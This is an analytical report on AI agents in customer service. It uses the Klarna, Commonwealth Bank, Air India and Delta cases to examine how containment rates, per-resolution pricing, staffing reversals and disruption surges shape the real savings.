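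The study took place at a large American business software company, which introduced its assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, in stages. This let the researchers compare staff who had the assistant with staff who were still waiting for it.

Less experienced and less skilled staff gained the most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. With the assistant, staff with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted staff with more than six months' experience. The best staff gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They may have followed suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves.

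The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Staff already knew how to solve the common ones, and the system had too few examples of the rarest. AI agents usually start with the common requests, so agent assist can save staff time on some of the remaining ones.

Newer evidence from a different kind of customer service shows much smaller gains. In the Alibaba trial, Ni and colleagues found that giving recently hired staff access to an assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. The assistant mainly helped staff identify the problem, which took them only 36 seconds on average, so it could save little time. Even when staff used its suggestions, chats were only about 4% shorter.

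As in the American study, the weakest staff benefited most. But the fifth of staff with the highest ratings before the trial received lower ratings when they had the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These staff spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, which may have interrupted a routine that worked.

The American company's customers had long, complex technical problems, while Taobao's staff followed standard procedures in short chats. The difference in results suggests that agent assist is most valuable for long requests, which are the most likely to remain after a firm automates the short ones.

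L'Oréal reports a far larger gain. Staff at 25 of its North American brands now close a case in about 2.5 minutes with AI, down from seven. Issuing a discount code used to take them ten minutes and about 15 screens. Now they type a request and the software generates the code in about a minute. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, but they show that a request can take a long time to handle only because the firm's systems are awkward. The faster handling also reduces what L'Oréal can gain from a customer-facing agent, because automating a 2.5-minute case saves much less staff time than automating a seven-minute one.

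### The price of a resolved request

Agents look cheaper than staff, but vendors charge by different units. Fin's *AI Customer Service Pricing Models Compared* lists Fin's agent at $0.99 per resolution and Salesforce's Agentforce at $2 per conversation, plus a subscription. According to Fini, Salesforce bought Fin in September 2026.

A business that pays per conversation also pays for the conversations its agent fails to resolve. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* notes that if an agent resolves 60% of its conversations, 40% of the business's spending buys no resolution. At $2 per conversation, each resolved request then costs $3.33. Fin has an obvious interest in this comparison, and its own pricing has a similar weakness. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, published by Fin's competitor My AskAI, says that Fin also charges $0.99 when a customer leaves without asking for more help,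 or when certain procedures end with a handover to staff.

In the earlier example of 10,000 chats, 7,000 ended without reaching staff, but only 4,000 customers got what they needed. If the firm paid $0.99 for each of the 7,000, each real resolution would cost it $1.73. If it instead paid $2 for each of the 10,000 chats, each real resolution would cost $5.

Whether an AI agent is cheaper than staff depends on where the staff work and which requests the agent handles. Suppose outsourced staff in a low-wage country cost $12 an hour and domestic staff cost $36. A five-minute request then costs $1 abroad and $3 at home. An agent that costs $0.99 per request saves one cent compared with outsourced staff and about $2 compared with domestic staff, even if it makes no mistakes.

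Counting the customers who come back can turn the saving into a loss. In the example of 1,000 requests, the agent costs about $640 to handle the 650 short ones and saves 2,275 minutes of staff time. That time costs $455 abroad and $1,365 at home, so the firm loses about $190 if the agent replaces outsourced staff and gains about $720 if it replaces domestic staff. Firms that have already moved their simplest requests abroad have the least to gain from automating them.

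Gartner (2026) forecasts that the cost of generative AI will rise to more than $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore staff cost at companies serving consumers. It gives three reasons: data centres will become more expensive, vendors will stop subsidizing prices to win customers, and more complex uses will need more computation and expensive specialists.

Higher data centre costs and the end of subsidies would make even simple requests more expensive to automate. But if the cost rises because agents handle harder requests, it should be compared with the cost of the longer time staff would need for them. At $12 an hour, $3 pays for 15 minutes of an outsourced employee's time, so an agent that resolved 15-minute requests for $3 would roughly break even. My AskAI found in June 2026 that Fin's price had stayed at $0.99 since the product's launch in 2023.

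### How the remaining jobs change

Service departments have changed employees' jobs more often than they have cut them. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 85% of service leaders were widening their staff's duties and 75% were moving staff into new roles within the department. To reduce staff numbers, 63% said they were not replacing people who leave. That is about three times the share who said AI had already reduced their staff, so many of the 63% were probably describing plans or had reasons other than AI.

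Reducing staff through attrition suits the way AI agents save time. An agent that handles a third of the short requests doesn't make any one employee redundant, because everyone handles a mixture and ends up with fewer, longer conversations. The department needs fewer people, but those who remain must be better at difficult cases. In a separate release, Gartner (2026) reports that 84% of service organizations plan to add new skills to frontline jobs. Its analyst Emily Potosky argues that firms that cut staff are doing so to pay for AI, and that the technology isn't ready to take over.

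Executives at Concentrix, which runs customer service for other firms, told investors that non-complex work fell from 7% to 5% of revenue in 2025, according to a transcript on AlphaStreet. Concentrix was deliberately moving towards complex work, so the fall doesn't measure how much simple work its clients automated.

Automating the easy part of the work can affect staff very differently from agent assist. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes an experiment in which a company assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, some of whom had a chatbot to do the routine work of filtering out uninterested customers. These salespeople therefore received harder cases. The less skilled among them became slower, while the most skilled kept their speed or improved.

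Novices therefore gain most from an assistant that suggests answers, but lose most when software takes the easy customers. A firm that automates its short requests also removes the ones new staff would normally learn from. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern that staff who only supervise AI agents may lose their knowledge of customers' problems, and would spend their days with customers the agent has already failed to help.

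Laws that guarantee access to a person could also increase demand for staff, regardless of how difficult requests are. Gartner expects such laws to increase the number of contacts that staff handle by 30% by 2028, because customers will ask for a person from the start.

### Easy cases first in the back office

Back-office automation also starts with the easy cases. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, should do best with routine bills from regular suppliers, because it can draw on their earlier invoices. An accounts department that automates 65% of its invoices may save much less than 65% of its time because, as in customer service, the cases left for people are the harder ones.

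Managers seem to think about entry-level work in a similar way. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. The researchers randomly told some firms that the tasks were standardized and clearly structured, and others that the work required professional judgement and independent problem-solving. They conclude that complexity reduces the risk of automation. The tasks were hypothetical, so the experiment measures what firms expect to do.

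Both kinds of work have easy cases, such as password resets in an IT department and questions about parcels in a shop, as well as hard ones, so task mix alone cannot explain why customer-facing agents would spread more slowly. The consequences of a failed attempt differ more. If the invoice agent fills in eight fields correctly and flags two, the employee starts with most of the typing done, and the supplier never knows there was a problem. On Taobao, customers had to sit through the agent's failed attempt, and those who became frustrated were harder to help afterwards.

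In the formula, L may be 15 minutes for a customer who comes back and one or two minutes for a flagged invoice. With L at two minutes and everything else as in the example, the saving would be 37% of staff time, almost the full 38%. This advantage depends on the agent flagging what it doesn't know. If it fills in an invoice wrongly without a warning, sorting out the error after payment can take far longer than 15 minutes.

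## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: two partial reversals

Klarna is probably the best-known company to have handed customer service to AI and then partly reversed the decision. In 2025 it changed its staffing policy but kept the AI agent, and it said that six months later the agent was doing more work than at its launch. Also in 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that it had linked to a voice bot.

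### The launch figures

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, so its customers ask about payment dates, faulty goods and purchases they don't recognize. In early 2024 it began using a customer-facing agent built on OpenAI's technology to answer these questions. Klarna calls the agent an assistant.

OpenAI's promotional page *Klarna* lists results from the AI agent's first month. The agent had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied with it as with staff, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers resolved problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the agent to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

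Klarna and OpenAI both benefit from good figures, and the page does not explain how Klarna measured them. Equal satisfaction scores are hard to interpret if staff received the more difficult chats. The two-thirds figure isn't a resolution rate, because it may include chats that the agent passed to staff.

Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the agent that February for *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The agent found the relevant part of Klarna's documentation, repeated it almost word for word and added details of his order. It answered within 20 seconds, switched to good Hungarian on request and made nothing up in 15 minutes of testing. When he raised a topic outside its limits, it transferred him to a person. Orosz thought it could replace first-line support, the staff who answer routine questions, but not the staff who handle harder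 ones.

### How much work 700 jobs is

Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wrote at the time that Klarna's outsourcing partners employed an average of 3,000 full-time staff on its customer service. The agent therefore handled two-thirds of the chats but did work equivalent to only 23% of those jobs.

If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, the 2.3 million chats would have taken staff about three minutes each. The other 1.15 million would have taken the remaining 2,300 staff about 19 minutes per chat, or less if they also answered phone calls. We would expect this pattern if AI agents take the shortest requests first.

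Orosz instead assumed the announcement meant that the agent did the work of 700 people on duty at every hour, which takes three shifts, or 2,100 jobs. That is 70% of 3,000, close to the agent's share of chats. On this reading, the agent's chats took about as long as everyone else's, nearly nine minutes each.

The forecast profit of $40 million gives some support to his version. It works out to about $57,000 a job for 700 jobs, which seems high for outsourced support work, and $19,000 a job for 2,100. But Siemiatkowski counted both the 700 and the 3,000 as full-time staff, so the natural comparison is between those two numbers. Orosz's own test also supports that comparison, since an agent that recites documentation and hands over anything unusual probably finishes mainly short chats.

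### What changed in May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. He said that cost had weighed too heavily in how the company organized the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

He may have been thinking partly of the outsourced staff, whom cost-cutting also affects, since he went on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support". Many readers took his remark more narrowly, as an admission that the agent was worse than people. Klarna did not publish a measure of the decline with his remarks, and its spokesperson was still citing fewer repeat inquiries.

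Ivanova reports that the pilot at first had only two people, both freelancers. Klarna planned to let freelancers choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. A spokesperson said that the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from hiring these freelancers, would still not replace employees who left.

According to CX Dive, a trade publication, Siemiatkowski also wanted the new staff to replace the thousands of workers Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Klarna wanted educated, well-paid people to handle the difficult conversations, and its spokesperson Clare Nordstrom said AI would keep solving "the easy stuff".

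A three-minute chat costs about $2 in wages at $41 an hour, so Klarna would have had a stronger financial reason to keep such chats with the AI agent than when cheaper contractors answered them.

Nordstrom also told CX Dive that the agent still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since launch, and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The last two figures match the first month's results, when times fell from 11 minutes to two, or 82%, and repeat issues fell by 25%. She may therefore have been repeating results that were more than a year old, which makes the two-thirds figure weaker evidence than it looks.

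### What the agent has done since

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the agent was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025).

That is 22% more work than in the first month, 21 months earlier. But Klarna's active consumers grew by 28% to 118 million over 2025 alone, according to its fourth-quarter results (Klarna, 2026). If customers needed help as often as before, the agent's share of the work stayed level or shrank slightly. Klarna may also have fixed some of the causes of common questions.

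The $60 million is hard to compare with the original forecast, because CXM gives no period for it. If it covers everything since launch, the agent saved about $34 million a year, less than the $40 million Klarna had predicted for 2024. If it covers one year, the agent saved considerably more than predicted.

Klarna has since started a second customer-facing project. On 17 November 2026 it opened a personal assistant to a small group of early users and announced a waiting list, according to Klarna's *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026). Customers can use WhatsApp or iMessage to have the assistant shop for them, arrange returns and make bookings, such as restaurant tables and babysitters. It also drafts email replies for customers to approve.

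The new assistant does a different job from the customer service agent, so it is not evidence that the older one improved. It does show that Klarna was still willing to let software act for its customers after its experience in 2025.

Klarna reversed a staffing policy. It had treated human support as a cost to reduce, but it began to promise every customer access to a person and to recruit some of those people itself. Neither change requires the AI agent to handle fewer chats. The promise mainly affects escalation, because customers who ask for a person must be able to reach one. The agent's share of chats could still fall if many more customers asked, but nothing Klarna has published suggests that this happened.

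### What the accounts show

Klarna's accounts are better evidence than its announcements, though they don't isolate the agent's effect on costs. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Klarna credited AI with much of its improvement in costs. Fintech Takes, a newsletter, checked the claim against the company's spending on "customer service and operations", which fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024.

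The agent launched in February 2024, so $47 million (56%) of the $84 million fall over the two years came before Klarna had it. The rate of decline hardly changed, from 16% in 2023 to 15% in 2024.

The table lists these figures with Klarna's later quarterly results. Shares of revenue are approximate, and the empty cell means the sources give no revenue figure for that year.

| Period | Customer service and operations, per quarter | Share of revenue |
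|---|---|---|
| 2022 (average) | $72 million | 15% |
| 2023 (average) | $60 million | |
| 2024 (average) | $51 million | 7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $51 million | 6.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | 5.6% |

Klarna was cutting costs across the company between 2022 and 2024. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Fintech Takes, customer service and operations costs fell by 8 percentage points as a share of revenue, technology and product development by 7, general and administrative costs by 7, and sales and marketing by 16. Customer service costs would therefore probably have fallen even without the AI agent. Orosz also argued that Klarna had been overspending on support and could have automated the basic questions years earlier without a language model.

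The accounts don't disprove the $40 million forecast. If the agent saved that much in 2024, and all of it fell within this line, the cost without it would have been $243 million, about the same as in 2023. That would mean Klarna's earlier cost-cutting stopped producing further savings just as the agent arrived. This could have happened, since the easiest savings come first and the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024. But the more obvious explanation is that the cost-cutting programme continued for another year with some help from the agent.

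The line also covers more than chat. It includes operations, as its name indicates, and Klarna does not break it down in its quarterly releases. It excludes payment processing and servicing, losses on loans and the cost of funding, which Klarna deducts earlier in its accounts as transaction costs. It also excludes technology and product development, a separate line where the cost of building an agent would normally go.

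Orosz's estimate implies that Klarna spent about $60 million a year on customer support before the agent, a quarter of the $240 million cost line in the 2023 accounts. At $57,000 a job, the 3,000 outsourced staff would instead have cost about $171 million, or 71% of that line. The share that an agent could affect is therefore very uncertain. At the lower estimate, three-quarters of the cost would remain even if an agent replaced all the service staff.

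Klarna (2026) reported in August that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier. Revenue rose by 27% to $1.042 billion, so the cost fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. This may not be an improvement, because Klarna's revenue per active consumer grew by 24%, and customers don't necessarily ask more questions when Klarna earns more from them. Klarna had 120 million active consumers, and the quarterly cost for each rose from about 46 cents to 48 cents.

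The spending is also nearly back to its quarterly average for 2023, the last year without the agent, though the company is now much larger. More generous staffing may have contributed. New products may have too, because Klarna's payment card went from 1.3 million active users to 6.5 million in the same year, and a card brings questions about lost cards and disputed payments. The accounts don't show how much each of these contributed, but they do show that the cost of customer service did not keep falling after Klarna introduced the agent.

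Klarna's headcount is a poor guide to changes in its customer service staffing. The company says its headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while revenue rose by 104%. But the 3,000 service staff it used in 2024 worked for other companies, so they would not normally be counted whether Klarna kept them or not.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was faster and easier to trace. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot, which sorts incoming calls, was already reducing the number that reached staff.

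The union disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It had an interest in this account, but the bank later conceded that workloads had increased and that the jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of an Australian Financial Review report.

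On 21 August, about three weeks after the bank put the jobs under review, Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that staff could stay, move to another job or leave voluntarily with a payout. Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologized to them. Crozier described the bot as still in use, so here too the company changed its staffing plan but kept the agent.

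The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Forty-five people on Australia's standard 38-hour week work a total of 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each lasted 51 minutes. At ten minutes each, the calls would occupy about nine people, or 18 if staff spent only half their time on the phone.

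The bank may have expected other savings, or the 2,000 figure may cover only part of what it expected from the bot. If neither is true, the cuts were too large even by the bank's own forecast, and the rise in calls only exposed the problem sooner.

The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed. If a line receives 50,000 calls a week and a bot handles 2,000 of them, a change in interest rates that brings in 3,000 extra calls would leave staff with 51,000, more than before, even though the bot did what the bank wanted. A firm that cuts jobs because of an agent's results is also assuming that demand will stay the same. The bank could have avoided relying on that assumption by keeping the staff until calls had fallen for a few months.

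Klarna's mistake, as Siemiatkowski described it, lowered quality, a problem that can build up for a year before anyone acts on it. Commonwealth Bank misjudged the amount of work, and its mistake showed up within weeks as overtime. The bank's staff were employees whose union could bring a dispute before a tribunal, where the bank had to defend its reasoning. Klarna's customer service workers were employed by outsourcing firms, and Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that those firms would move them to other clients.

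### Why these two cases are famous

Reversals make better stories than plans that go ahead, so the cases people remember are a biased sample. Suppose 100 firms cut service staff after bringing in agents and 20 of them later reverse the cuts. If journalists write about half of the reversals but only one in 20 of the other firms, readers see ten reversals and four firms that carried on. They would conclude that 71% of such cuts are reversed, when the real figure is 20%.

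Retelling makes the bias worse. Chum (2026), published in August, is titled *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"). The 2024 announcement was that the agent did as much work as 700 full-time staff, and those staff were not Klarna's employees. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still used Klarna as an example that November, 18 months after a pilot that began with two freelancers.

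Companies that sell AI create the opposite bias by publicizing their customers' successes. OpenAI's page on Klarna gives the first month's results but doesn't mention the 2025 change of policy. Klarna also had investors to impress when it presented its savings from AI in a prospectus. Reading only vendors' case studies would be as misleading as reading only about rehiring.

Cuts that firms never reversed are hard to find, partly because firms have little reason to announce them. The clearest example in writing about Klarna is much older than language models. A software engineer told Orosz that Citibank decided around 2008 to automate its first-line phone support. Over two years the team automated 95% of phone requests and closed a call centre in Mexico with 7,000 employees, and Citibank did not boast about it at the time. This is one person's recollection, and the system was closer to a phone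 menu than an AI agent.

Citibank also connected its valuable callers directly to staff, after finding that its automated system annoyed customers and might drive those callers away. Everyone else still got the automated system. In 2025 Klarna promised all its customers the option of reaching a person, which Citibank had kept for its most profitable ones. Citibank could make its exception quietly, as a rule in its software, but even a modest correction by Klarna became news because the company had advertised its agent as a replacement for people.

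A firm that shrinks its service department through attrition, or by giving an outsourcing firm less work, has no layoff decision to reverse publicly. Klarna mostly did not reverse course. By November 2025 its agent was doing more work than at launch, and Klarna has not reported that the outsourced jobs came back.

Surveys avoid some of this bias because they include firms that get no press coverage. In the Gartner survey that Gibson reported, three times as many leaders had cut service staff because of AI as had rehired, so reversal was common but not the usual outcome.

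Publicity also skews the comparison with the back office. Customers notice a bad chat agent, and a union can count calls, whereas a failed invoice agent can disappear unnoticed. Some reversals outside customer service do reach the press, and IBTimes UK discusses Ford's use of AI in quality control alongside Klarna. But customer service would probably have more famous failures even if agents failed equally often in both kinds of work.

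## What airlines and telecom companies have deployed

Air India gave its customers an AI assistant in 2023 and is still building many of its internal agents. Delta Air Lines brought AI to its staff about two years before it offered customers an assistant. Both airlines have described their internal and customer-facing AI, so we can compare the two within one firm, under the same managers and budget. Nearly all the figures are the airlines' own claims or come from Microsoft, which supplies Air India.

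Telecom companies also handle a huge number of customer contacts, but a wrong phone bill is a very different problem from a cancelled flight. The comparison below is based on the kinds of calls telecoms receive and on invented prices, not on results from particular telecom companies.

### Air India's assistant

Air India's own developers began building an assistant with OpenAI's models, accessed through Microsoft's cloud, when customer queries were overwhelming the airline's support channels. They had a version answering customers within six months, according to Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026).

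Air India's assistant, first called Maharaja and now AI.g, answered questions about baggage, check-in, flight changes and refunds in Hindi, English, French and German. Early on, it passed about 15% of queries to staff, according to Passenger Self Service's *Air India using AI virtual agent to revolutionise passenger experience*.

By February 2026 the assistant was receiving about 40,000 queries a day on more than 1,300 different questions, and passing on 3% of the queries. If a customer asks about flying with a Labrador, it identifies a Labrador as a pet and explains the pet policy, without a pre-programmed reply about Labradors. A keyword chatbot could do this only if its list included the word "Labrador".

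The assistant can also answer questions about booking changes and refunds in seconds, but a customer could still wait weeks for the money. In February, Air India was still testing agents to process refunds across its various systems. Microsoft says these agents could cut the processing time from weeks to hours.

### What the 97% leaves out

Air India's *Rebuilding the digital core* (2026), a company statement from April, reports that AI.g has handled more than 17 million queries since its launch and has a containment rate of 97%. Microsoft calls the same figure a success rate but explains it as the share of queries that did not reach staff, so it includes customers who gave up or phoned the airline later.

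The 97% figure also leaves out customers who never tried the assistant. Microsoft reports that about half of Air India's customers choose AI.g first and the other half prefer a person. If every customer made one contact, the assistant would finish 97% of half the contacts, or just under 49% of the total. Customers with complicated problems are probably more likely to go straight to a person, so the assistant's contacts should also be easier.

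The containment rate also depends on whether it is measured per query or per session. Air India reports 18,000 sessions a day, or about 2.2 queries per session at 40,000 queries a day. The 3% of queries that need staff come to 1,200 a day. If each came from a different session, staff would have to join 6.7% of sessions, and the containment rate per session would be about 93%.

The rate has not changed for some time. Microsoft's *Air India elevates customer support while saving money with Azure AI, data, and apps* (2024) already put it at 97% in November 2024. The rate may have stayed level because the assistant took on harder questions as it improved, or the companies may have repeated an old number.

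Microsoft also reported in 2024 that Air India's call volumes had stayed level while its passenger traffic doubled, so calls per passenger fell by half. The assistant probably helped, but the airline was also rebuilding its website and app. It now sends customers more than a million notifications a day, and a passenger already notified of a gate change doesn't need to ask about it.

If the assistant did absorb the extra demand, the airline avoided hiring more staff, and that would not appear in any survey of job cuts.

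### AI inside Air India

Air India says that automation handles about 180,000 crew requests a year, and that a generative AI assistant called DG helps employees find what they need. Its engineers use software that predicts when aircraft will need maintenance and which spare parts to stock. More than 30 "agent-led workflows" were in progress in April 2026, with no published completion date.

Air India's customer assistant has as many sessions in ten days as its crew system has requests in a year. The difference is weak evidence of which kind of system the airline trusts more, because an airline has many more passengers than crew members. Air India also does not say whether a language model or rule-based software handles the crew requests, and only a system that uses a language model could count as an agent.

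Air India's outdated computer systems may explain why it deployed customer-facing AI first. The airline says it was the last in the world to use its obsolete reservations system, and that employees did official business through more than a thousand personal Gmail accounts because they lacked reliable company email. It has since modernized more than 140 systems in a $200 million programme.

An assistant that explains an airline's pet policy needs little more than the policy's text. An agent that processes a refund has to find the booking, check the fare rules, instruct the payment system and update the accounts, and it will fail if any of those systems is unreliable. A company with poor internal software may therefore find it easier to offer customers an assistant than to automate its back office.

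Air India also risked less than an airline with good service would have, because its customers were already waiting a long time for answers. Even an imperfect assistant could be an improvement for many of them.

### Delta's staff went first

Delta executives told investors in December 2023 that the company had begun experimenting the previous month with AI for its reservations staff and for setting ticket prices, according to Skift (2023). Chief executive Ed Bastian wanted customers who spent five minutes on hold to get an answer in five seconds. He warned that letting computers control badly organized information would produce "hallucinations on steroids", meaning many confident false statements.

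The next detailed account came in a letter to three US senators who suspected Delta of using AI to charge each customer a personal price. Delta (2025) denied this and listed its uses of AI. Reservations staff had a search tool for finding answers to complex questions. Maintenance planners and crew schedulers had software that predicted which aircraft would need work and where the airline might need replacement crew. In some test markets, software from the vendor Fetcherr recommended ticket prices, which analysts supervised and adjusted.

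Delta began offering customers their own assistant, Delta Concierge, in late October 2025, starting with a trial version for selected members of SkyMiles, its free loyalty programme. AirlineGeeks' *Delta Rolls Out AI Assistant* (2025) reports that the assistant answered questions about flight times, seats, bags and loyalty benefits, and connected customers to staff when it could not answer. Delta planned to add features in phases through 2026.

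The gap between staff and customers was therefore almost two years. This may overstate Delta's caution, since it runs from the start of experiments in 2023 to a public release in 2025. Delta has not said when it began developing Concierge.

### What Concierge may do

Delta opened Concierge to all SkyMiles members in August 2026. According to Delta's *More control, fewer taps*, it can track bags, look up a customer's miles, suggest other flights after a disruption and help with rebooking. It can also cancel an eligible trip during the chat and either issue an eCredit for a later Delta flight or submit a refund request.

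Delta's assistant can complete an eCredit transaction by itself but, according to Delta, only starts a refund. An eCredit, unlike a refund, keeps the customer's money at Delta. Delta doesn't say whether a person or another program approves the refund.

Delta's Concierge can cancel only whole itineraries, so a traveller who wants to keep the outbound flight and drop the return must use another channel. Delta gives no reason, but partial cancellations are harder because the airline has to work out what the remaining flight is worth under the fare rules.

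Delta still labels Concierge a beta and says it has supported "thousands" of interactions. If "thousands" means fewer than 18,000, Air India's assistant has more sessions in one day than Concierge had in roughly its first nine months. However, most customers could not use Concierge for much of that time, and in July it had reached only a little over half of the people who use Delta's app.

Concierge is more autonomous than the internal tools Delta has described. It cancels trips without any employee involved, whereas a planner decides how to act on the maintenance software's predictions and analysts supervise the price recommendations. The customer's request replaces an employee's approval, which is reasonable when the customer bears the consequences, but customers could not approve a decision to delay an engine repair in the same way.

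Delta's staff tools can also fail in front of customers. In October 2026 a member with Diamond Medallion status, a high loyalty tier, complained about dealing with Delta's chat staff. The emailed reply began with a line from an AI drafting tool describing the text as a more polished version with a warm, empathetic tone. One Mile at a Time's *Delta Emails Diamond Medallion, Forgets To Delete AI Prompt About Being Warm & Empathetic* (2026) took the story from a social media post. The email shows that an employee can send an AI draft without reading its first sentence, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

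### Where Delta expects the money

Bastian said in August 2026 that AI could improve Delta's profitability by 50%. The examples in WSB-TV's *Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits* (2026) are all internal: predicting maintenance problems, managing crews and saving fuel. Delta's fuel bill helps explain this focus. Delta (2026) told investors that it spent $4.4 billion on fuel in the second quarter of 2026, so using 1% less would have saved $44 million, about 3% of that quarter's pre-tax profit.

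Internal AI can also reduce the number of customers who need help. Delta says that maintenance-related delays and cancellations fell, partly because of predictive maintenance, so fewer passengers should have needed to rebook. HMRC's estimate that most of its calls came from failures, delays and mistakes also suggests that preventing problems would reduce calls.

Delta also uses its employees as a selling point. Bastian told Fortune (2026) that they should see AI as a tool for doing their jobs better, not as a replacement. An airline that charges more for better service risks more when a customer has a bad conversation with a machine, which may be another reason Delta moved more slowly than Air India.

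The table sets the two airlines' uses side by side. Empty cells mean that the airline has not published the information.

| Use of AI | Start | Scale | What it does without an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India: AI.g, for customers | May 2023 | 18,000 sessions a day | Answers questions, with 97% containment |
| Air India: crew requests | | About 180,000 a year | Handles requests, by unspecified software |
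| Air India: refund processing | On trial in February 2026 | | |
| Delta: help for reservations staff | Experiments from about November 2023 | | Finds information for staff to use |
| Delta: ticket pricing | Experiments from about November 2023 | Test markets in July 2025 | Recommends prices, which analysts oversee |
| Delta: maintenance prediction | In use by July 2025 | | Predicts needs for planners |
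| Delta: Concierge, for customers | Late October 2025 | "Thousands" of interactions by August 2026 | Answers questions, cancels whole itineraries, issues eCredits |

Most of the internal entries are not agents. Software that estimates when a part will wear out, for example, predicts from data and need not use a language model or take any action. When executives say that AI is further along in operations than in customer service, they may be comparing prediction software with agents. Air India's refund trial is the closest entry in the table to a back-office agent, and it came almost three years after the customer assistant.

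### Other airlines start with sales and simple requests

Several airlines have recently started using AI at the point of sale, where mistakes do little harm because shoppers can ignore a poor suggestion and aren't left stranded by it. Iberia launched an app inside ChatGPT for planning and booking trips (Falconer, 2026, *Iberia launches ChatGPT app to enhance AI-powered travel planning and booking*). Southwest followed in October with a way to find and shop for flights in ChatGPT (Falconer, 2026, *Southwest Airlines launches ChatGPT plugin to help travellers discover and shop for flights*).

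The Turkish airline Pegasus is starting with its phone line. It has invested in the vendor Zingly.ai and is introducing voice AI for common passenger requests in phases that run to the middle of 2027 (Adams, 2026, *Pegasus Airlines invests in Zingly.ai for AI voice customer service*). The rollout is scheduled to take most of a year, although it covers only common requests.

Airlines disagree about software that acts for the customer. United plans to stop AI assistants from booking its tickets, according to ch-aviation's *United Airlines to ban AI assistants from booking tickets*. *AI*, by the aviation research firm CAPA, describes a contest over who controls the customer relationship when an AI does the shopping. An airline may be willing to run its own agent but refuse other companies' agents, because whoever runs the agent decides which flights the customer sees first.

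### When thousands of flights stop at once

On Friday, 13 November 2026, a communications failure led the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day and thousands more on Saturday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Delta CEO Ed Bastian believes 'human error' and faulty equipment led to...*). If the average cancelled flight had 100 passengers, Friday's cancellations left about 1.25 million people needing new plans.

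This was the first nationwide stop since a system outage in January 2023, and only the second since the attacks of September 2001. Storms and computer failures cause smaller stops much more often. All of these stops are difficult for an AI agent because the rules change while customers are asking about them.

King (2026), in *FAA ground stop*, compared the terms airlines offered on the Saturday morning, which were subject to change. American let passengers change flights once without a fee if they had bought their tickets by 12 November and were using certain airports. They had to rebook by 14 November and keep the same two cities. Delta's offer covered tickets issued by 14 November for travel from 13 to 15 November. It waived any fare difference within the same cabin, though passengers who changed cities might have to pay one.

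A traveller who bought a ticket on 13 November for a flight the next day qualified for a free change on Delta but not on American. An agent working from the previous week's instructions would get the Delta case wrong, and a Canadian tribunal has already held an airline responsible for its chatbot's bad advice. But an airline can update an agent's instructions in one place, while thousands of service staff each have to read the new rules. A promptly updated agent could therefore be more accurate than staff during a disruption.

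Seats are harder for an agent to handle. Hundreds of passengers may want the last 20 seats to Chicago, so if an agent offers a seat and then fails to complete the booking, the customer may be unable to travel that day, which an apology and a refund the following week can't fix.

Disruption also increases the number of staff an airline needs. On an ordinary day, an airline might receive 20,000 contacts, of which its AI agent finishes 80% and staff take the other 4,000. On a bad day, it might receive 100,000 harder contacts, of which the agent finishes only 60%. Staff would then receive 40,000 contacts, ten times the usual number, although total contacts rose only fivefold.

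If the airline has cut its staff to match the ordinary 4,000 contacts a day, the remaining 40,000 contacts will take ten days. Before it had the agent, its larger staff could handle 20,000 contacts a day and would have cleared all 100,000 in five days. The 60,000 customers the agent helps get an answer immediately, but the other 40,000, who have the worst problems, wait twice as long. To avoid this, the airline has to keep more staff than it needs on ordinary days, which reduces its savings.

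Air India has not published a separate containment rate for disrupted days, so the size of this effect can't be determined from its 97% rate. AirlineGeeks reported that Delta's Concierge also hands customers to staff when it cannot answer, so a disruption could send Delta's staff a similar surge of customers.

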